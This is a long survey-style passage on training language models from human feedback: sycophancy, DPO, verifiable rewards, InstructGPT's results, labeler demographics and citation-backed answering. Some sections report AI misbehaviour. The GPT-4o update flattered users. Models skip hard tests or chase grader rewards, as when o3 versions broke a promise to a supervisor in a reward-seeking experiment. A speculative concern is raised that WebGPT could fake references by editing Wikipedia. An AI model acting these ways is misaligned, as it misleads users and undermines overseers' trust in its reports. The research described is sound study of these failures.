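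To see whether human preferences were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a short correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, since the corrections gave no explanation and another reward model had picked each persuasive response from 4,096 candidates. When the corrections explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic response 45% of the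 time.

Preference training is probably only one cause of sycophancy. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. These included versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning, so learning to act as an assistant may be enough to produce the behavior.

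A change in the reward seemed to make sycophancy much worse in spring 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

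OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature made it stronger, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other results looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a response, which doesn't reliably show whether the advice was sound.

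### Learning from preferences without a reward model

The three-step procedure is complicated and takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 days of processor time to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

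DPO starts from a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used. For a given reward and KL penalty, the ideal model has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results to add up to one. Turned around, this means that the reward can be read off from how much the probabilities have changed:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

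Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, $c(x)$ cancels when this expression goes into the pairwise loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred response four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.59. Developers can therefore skip both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024) mentions a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which needs only a judgement of whether each response is desirable, rather than pairs of responses.

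Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that results from DPO-type methods followed Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning surprisingly well. This makes sense because the model is still fitting a limited set of comparisons and can drift into responses that the comparisons barely cover. It is harder to say how many comparisons would prevent this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

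### Feedback from AI models

Developers can also use an AI model instead of people to compare responses. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives an example prompt for such a judge, containing a conversation and two possible responses. The judge must pick the response that better fits a stated principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives", and may answer only A or B. Developers can then use its choices as they would a human labeler's.

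AI feedback is cheap, and developers can change the standard by rewriting the prompt. People still choose the principles, but the AI judge's biases affect every comparison. Developers can also combine human and AI feedback. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic used human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness for Claude 2's reward model.

### Rewards that a program can check

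For some tasks, developers can train a model without human preferences. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks as the reward, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it sounds persuasive.

An automatic check is still a proxy. A model can learn to skip the difficult tests instead of writing code that passes them. More generally, a model may learn to work out what the grader will reward and pursue that, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

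Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by teaching two copies of a model opposite things about the grader. They fine-tuned each copy on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed the tool to finish.

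They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
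| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it predicted would earn a reward. It broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so nearly all of the change came from the documents about honesty. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, where the model increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

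These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the public version of o3. The experiment suggests that long training against any grader can teach a model to pay attention to the grader, but it does not single out human feedback as the cause.

### What human preferences still do

Developers now combine human preferences with other training signals. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, quoted in Willison (2025), post-training starts with a base model and supervised fine-tuning, much as InstructGPT's did. The reinforcement learning that follows can combine several rewards, and in this update a new reward weakened the influence of the main one. The open models that Yao and colleagues studied in 2026 also went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization before release.

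Human preferences remain most useful for judging qualities that a program can't definitively check, such as the tone of a reply or the quality of a story. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford, still counts the workers who rank model outputs among the people on whom development depends. It adds that managers and clients often decide which values those workers should put first. The "human preference" that a reward model learns is therefore partly the labelers' own taste and partly the instructions they were paid to follow.

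## What did the InstructGPT experiment show?

Ouyang and colleagues posted the InstructGPT paper on 4 March 2022. Earlier work had applied RLHF to single tasks such as summarizing, whereas InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed. In the best-known result, people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result holds up under most of the obvious checks, but it shows which responses people liked and is weak evidence about which model could do more.

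### The labelers and their data

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. A screening test measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough cutoff of 75%. The researchers also graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts.

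The project needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent any to GPT-3, so the labelers invented the first ones themselves. In early 2021 OpenAI released a test version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations, and collected the prompts that customers typed into its web interface. The final training data used both sources:

| Stage of training | Prompts | From labelers | From customers |
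|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts, so customers influenced the model mostly through the later stages of training. For the comparison data, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The 33,207 comparison prompts therefore produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

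In the comparison data, customers' prompts most often asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. These made up 45.6% of the prompts, followed by open questions at 12.4%, brainstorming at 11.2% and chat at 8.4%. Classification made up only 3.5%. More than 96% of the data was in English, and when the researchers asked for the time-travelling frog story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English.

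The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. During the demonstration stage, the models began to get worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen after one pass through the data. But labelers' ratings kept improving with further passes, so the researchers trained for 16 passes.

### Results on customers' prompts

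For the main test, the researchers used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. GPT-3 did worst. It improved when the researchers put a few worked examples before each prompt. Two researchers had each spent an hour experimenting to choose these examples. GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations did better still, and the models trained with RLHF did best.

When labelers compared outputs from models with 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with the worked examples 71% of the time. Adding the examples reduced the odds in InstructGPT's favor from nearly six to one to about two and a half to one, so much of the gap was due to prompting.

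Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 datasets. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Those datasets consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. InstructGPT had also trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so the comparison shows only which data suited those customers better.

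Labelers also recorded specific faults. On tasks such as summarizing, where the response should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also more likely to attempt the right task and to follow explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

Results were less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The first version of the paper reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ouyang and colleagues say only "more often". They thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had overstated the gains. When people scored the answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

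InstructGPT could also answer as if a false premise were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state.

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive. When the models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When they were instructed to write the most biased and offensive continuation possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.29. All three results are consistent with InstructGPT being better than GPT-3 at following instructions.

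Bias did not fall. One test used pairs of sentences that differ in a single detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between them:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between two options scores 1, the least biased result, and a split of 79% to 21% scores about 0.74. On the test of gender and occupations, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. An instruction to be respectful raised GPT-3's score to 0.796 but lowered InstructGPT's to 0.696. The score is the same whether a model favours a stereotype or its opposite, and Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT may simply have become more certain of its choices.

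### Losses on standard tests

An alignment tax is ability that a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to behave as people want. These results, without examples in the prompt, show how large the tax was after RLHF and how far the pretraining text in InstructGPT's training reduced it:

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF without pretraining text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
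|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD, F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| Passage questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP, F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| Choosing the best continuation (HellaSwag, % correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |

F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the expected ones. Adding the pretraining text recovered about 78% of the performance lost on SQuAD and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. On HellaSwag, InstructGPT ended up ahead of GPT-3.

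With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and nearly matched it on DROP (33.3 against 35.3). A few examples could not have restored an ability the model no longer had, so part of the zero-shot loss on DROP probably came from answering in a format that did not suit the test. On translation, InstructGPT remained about three points behind even with examples.

The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not undo the losses, and it greatly reduced the reward.

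### The cost

Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a full day at a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

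The two later runs together used about 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, further work on alignment was a better investment than larger models. The later runs need so little computing because they start from a pretrained model.

These figures do not include the labelers. In a checklist attached to the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues state that they did not disclose hourly wages or total pay. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair. The following year, NBC News reported that OpenAI paid some data-labeling contractors as little as $15 an hour, according to Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour*. Geo News profiled one such worker, Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, in *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023). The InstructGPT paper thanks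 him as a labeler, but his pay for that project is not public.

### Was the comparison fair?

The labelers had to guess what customers wanted without seeing how those customers would use the responses, and most comparisons had only one labeler. The test prompts also came from people who were already using a version of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, to check whether the choice of prompts explained the result. Many of these prompts were the openings of documents rather than instructions. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

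They also hired a second group of labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. In a further check, the researchers divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the groups used for training, and 69.6% of choices by the group left out.

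InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of particular labelers. The checks are weaker evidence about the wider public, since both groups of labelers came through the same two companies. They also don't show whether labelers misread prompts, because the second group had to guess what customers wanted too.

The paper's percentages do not strictly apply to the InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered to customers. OpenAI notes that those were updated versions, trained on the same feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method.

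### Why "preferred" does not mean "more capable"

Even a perfectly fair preference test does not rank models by ability. If a small model answers a request for a story with a passable story, and a large one answers with three writing exercises, a labeler will prefer the small model's response, no matter how well the large model could have written the story with a better prompt.

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was much less capable than the full GPT-3 by most of the paper's measures. It scored lower on all eight standard tests of reading, reasoning, translation and sentiment, with and without worked examples. On HellaSwag, it chose the right continuation 55% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-3. However, its summaries matched reference summaries slightly better than GPT-3's.

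People also judge only what they can see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two common errors in preference data: raters tend to see longer answers as more helpful, and they may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. A model can therefore win comparisons by producing longer or more fluent answers, without any gain in knowledge.

The result is still important because customers have to work with the responses they get, and people more often preferred the small model's responses to a request with no extra prompting.

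### Whose preferences did the model learn?

Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. On the rest, they had no shared preference to learn, and the training data usually recorded the choice of whichever labeler received the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues say that the wishes of several specific groups shaped the model, and that they did not align it to human values in general. Labelers wrote and ranked the responses, while the researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose what to ask, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees, so people in the company's social circle were overrepresented.

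Of the 19 labelers surveyed, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. This picture is rough, since each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

The researchers' instructions to labelers visibly affected the model. They told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. During training, they also told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the resulting model offered tips on stealing from a grocery store. They reversed these priorities for the final evaluation, so the same labelers could represent different preferences at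 different times.

#### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and the company AI21 Labs with American public opinion. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and recorded how much probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these distributions with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using this score:

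$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distributions of answers, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times steps moved when turning one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options, a group splits evenly between the first two, and a model puts all its probability on the first. Half the probability has to move one step, so $W$ is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

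The table compares GPT-3's base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is relative, because the later model matched every group in the table less well than davinci did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people within real groups disagree. On contentious topics it came closest to the most common answer among liberals and moderates, but it did not reproduce the range of views within those groups.

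The favored groups resemble InstructGPT's labelers in some respects, such as education. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the model had learned its labelers' opinions, since OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. The resemblance is also limited because most of the surveyed labelers were not American, while the Pew surveys cover only Americans.

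The shift did not require reinforcement learning either. OpenAI trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, without it, by fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated responses, and that model also leaned towards liberals. But AI21's tuned model behaved much like a base model, so tuning does not always produce this lean.

#### Opinions in the reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, later examined reward models directly by giving seven open models survey questions with possible answers and converting their scores into probabilities. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models. Adding a description of a group to the prompt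 did not remove the imbalance.

The two studies tested different kinds of model from different developers, so they don't contradict each other. A reward model also starts out as a language model, and the base models in the earlier study were closest to people on lower incomes. Some of what Elle measured may therefore have come from pretraining rather than the comparisons.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found good evidence that this happens. They took ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma and used each to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model on each base. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

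Across the ten models, those built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. The base models differed in the same way. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference "surprisingly durable". One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the experiment shows that two developers could collect the same human judgements and still reward different things.

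#### Are the judgements preferences at all?

Research in 2026 has also questioned the comparisons themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions, so they would not cancel out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters' judgements can vary with their state while working, as well as with their background.

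Other disagreements are genuine, and developers have to decide how to handle them. A standard reward model pools everyone's choices into one score. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that this hides answers that a sizeable group finds acceptable, and cites an earlier study of 1,500 people in 75 countries in which preferences varied by person and context. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's judgements might deserve more weight than the average.

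Developers therefore have to choose which annotators to hire, what to tell them, when to discard their answers and how to combine the rest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers make these choices very differently, and that their technical reports often give only partial reasons or none.

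## How did models come to answer questions by combining unstructured text?

InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 when it worked from a text the user supplied, but for other questions it relied on what it had learned in pretraining. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers connected language models to search, so that a model could retrieve relevant text before answering a question. They then used human feedback to train models to write answers from that text.

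### One question, three methods

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated. A computer can answer this factual question in at least three ways.

Software can answer some questions by looking them up in a structured database. For example, a table of domestic animals might list each animal's wild ancestor and region of origin. If someone asks where goats originated, the software turns the question into a query, finds the row for goats and returns the region. The answer is as reliable as the table, and if the table has no row for goats, the software returns nothing. But the software can answer only the questions that the table's builders planned for, so it can't explain why people domesticated goats so early.

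Another method is to copy the answer out of ordinary text. SQuAD, a dataset from 2016, pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage, and every answer is a span, or continuous stretch of words, from that passage. A typical model estimates how likely the answer is to start at each token and how likely it is to end there, then picks the best combination of start and end. Menick and colleagues' system found a web page that traces goats to a wild ibex "in western Asia", from which a span-extracting model would copy "western Asia".

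Outside a test like SQuAD, the computer also has to find the passage. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, describe a common method, in which a neural network converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. The system multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a larger number for texts that belong together:

$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{question}) \propto e^{\,v_{\text{passage}} \cdot v_{\text{question}}}$$

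If three passages get totals of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. A second model then reads the top passages and produces the answer. For dense passage retrieval, researchers trained the retriever on questions with known relevant passages. For REALM and RAG, two other systems from 2020, researchers trained the retriever and the answering model together.

The third method is to compose a new answer. Menick and colleagues' system replied that the ancestors of the domestic goat originated in western Asia, a sentence that does not appear in its source. Composing adds little here, but it is essential when the answer may be spread over several pages, as with the question of why people domesticated goats so early.

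Researchers tested long answers on ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". In 2021, people preferred the best earlier system's answers to the top Reddit answers only 23% of the time, according to Nakano and colleagues. They relied on human comparisons because automatic scores such as ROUGE were a poor guide to quality, as they were for summaries.

### Memory and documents

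A model with search draws on what it learned in pretraining and on the documents it retrieves for the question. Pretraining let GPT-3 answer 64% of one set of trivia questions without any documents, but this knowledge stops at the date of the training data, and neither the user nor the model can trace a remembered fact to its source. Retrieved documents can be current, and the user can check them. The model still needs its pretraining to choose search terms and make sense of the pages.

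Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested these abilities separately. The memory test has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, chosen because open models found them hard. Another test gives the model a search tool, and a third checks whether a long response sticks to a supplied document. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, from late 2025:

| Model | From memory | With search | Sticking to a document |
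|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

The tests use different questions, so the gap between the first two columns does not measure how much search helps. With search, Claude did nearly as well as GPT-5 despite a much lower memory score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than both even though its memory score was higher. Claude's low memory score doesn't show that it made up the most facts, because accuracy counts a refusal to guess the same as a wrong answer. In the last column, even the best of the 15 models tested failed on about a quarter of responses when given the right document.

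### WebGPT

In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-based web browser. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, its past actions, any quotes it had collected and part of the current page. It replied with a command to search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps.

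In one example, the question is how to train neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The record shows a search for those words, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quotation and a return to the search results, with 96 actions left. After browsing, the model received the question and the collected quotes, and wrote an answer that cited them.

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands at first, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, 92% of them from ELI5, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their browsing and their answers. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on roughly 16,000, using the same pairwise formula as InstructGPT.

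They then tried two ways of using the reward model. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the imitation model 58% of the time after reinforcement learning, and 68% of the time when the reward model instead chose the best of 64 answers from the imitation model. Combining the two methods helped little more than best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards which had been useful, and that reinforcement learning may have over-optimized the reward model.

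The best-of-64 model's answers beat those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. One would not expect a model that only imitates people to pass 50%, so it probably learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the demonstrations. However, imitation can also average out individual people's mistakes.

Contractors preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Because Reddit answers rarely cite sources, the researchers removed the model's citations for this test and hired new contractors with minimal instructions. They consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful because many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers, and because forum users want original, simple explanations, which the contractors were not asked to look for.

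#### Why the answers had to have references

Checking a claim from scratch can take expertise, even with a search engine. It is much easier to check whether a quoted passage supports the claim, and labelers agree more often when they do this. References therefore gave the researchers more accurate training data and let users check answers for themselves.

Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 75% of its answers were true and 54%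 were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

They also worried that citations would make the remaining errors more persuasive, so users might rely on WebGPT too much. Live web access posed another risk. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They judged this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow links, but argued that more capable models should need stronger proof of safety before getting web access.

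### GopherCite and Sparrow

Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, built GopherCite from a language model with 280 billion parameters. It sent the user's question to Google unchanged, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a quotation. Software kept the model from inventing quotations by restricting them to text that appeared in the source.

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both standards on small, filtered sets of test questions:

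| System | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Best result when a reward model chose among answers | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Human reference answers with evidence | 83.5 | not measured |

The sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the scores are uncertain by about six to eight points either way. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, its success rate rose above 90% for the short questions and above 80% for ELI5.

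*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to conversation with Sparrow, another DeepMind model. Before each reply, Sparrow had to decide whether to search. Its best version wrote four replies using search results and four without, and reward models picked one. Its choice to show evidence matched raters' views about 90% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that had no such training and always searched.

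Glaese and colleagues then fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations and judged about 80% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true. Only 63% were fully true, compared with 44% for the untrained model without search. The check was small and done by Sparrow's own developers, who add that finding questions it gets wrong "is not challenging".

### Why supported answers can be false

When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan. Raters judged the answer both plausible and supported. Across the whole TruthfulQA benchmark, 59% of GopherCite's answers met both standards, but only 22% were true.

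Some true answers are hard to support with a quotation because people rarely write them down. GopherCite correctly answered a question about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains by quoting a web page that debunks it. But few writers state that an energy drink does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something has no good evidence for that answer. Other true claims are too broad for one quotation. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations.

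A further weakness of the training is that GopherCite's reward model and human raters were given the quotation but not the rest of the page. Neither could account for a contradiction in the next paragraph, or for several other studies that had failed to reproduce a result. Preference training therefore taught the model to produce evidence that looked sufficient to someone with no other information. Raters also miss errors in the text they can see. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure WebGPT's hallucinations on ELI5 because labelers found subtle ones hard to spot.

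Later research found that citations can sway people even when they are irrelevant. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from search-enabled models. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.29, but irrelevant citations helped almost as much, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

How much people reward accuracy when they compare answers depends on who they are and how carefully they check. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers favored fewer citations from more varied sources, and penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

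### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained none. Pretraining trains a model to match the whole distribution of text. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by repeating its training text, but neither strategy matches that distribution well.

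Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is then tied to its error rate on the test:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

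Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses to a question. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model is calibrated, meaning how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test statements, it must give a false answer at least 19% of the time.

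Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a stranger's date of birth the way it can work out the spelling of a new plural. Kalai and colleagues show that for such facts the error rate should be at least about as high as the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

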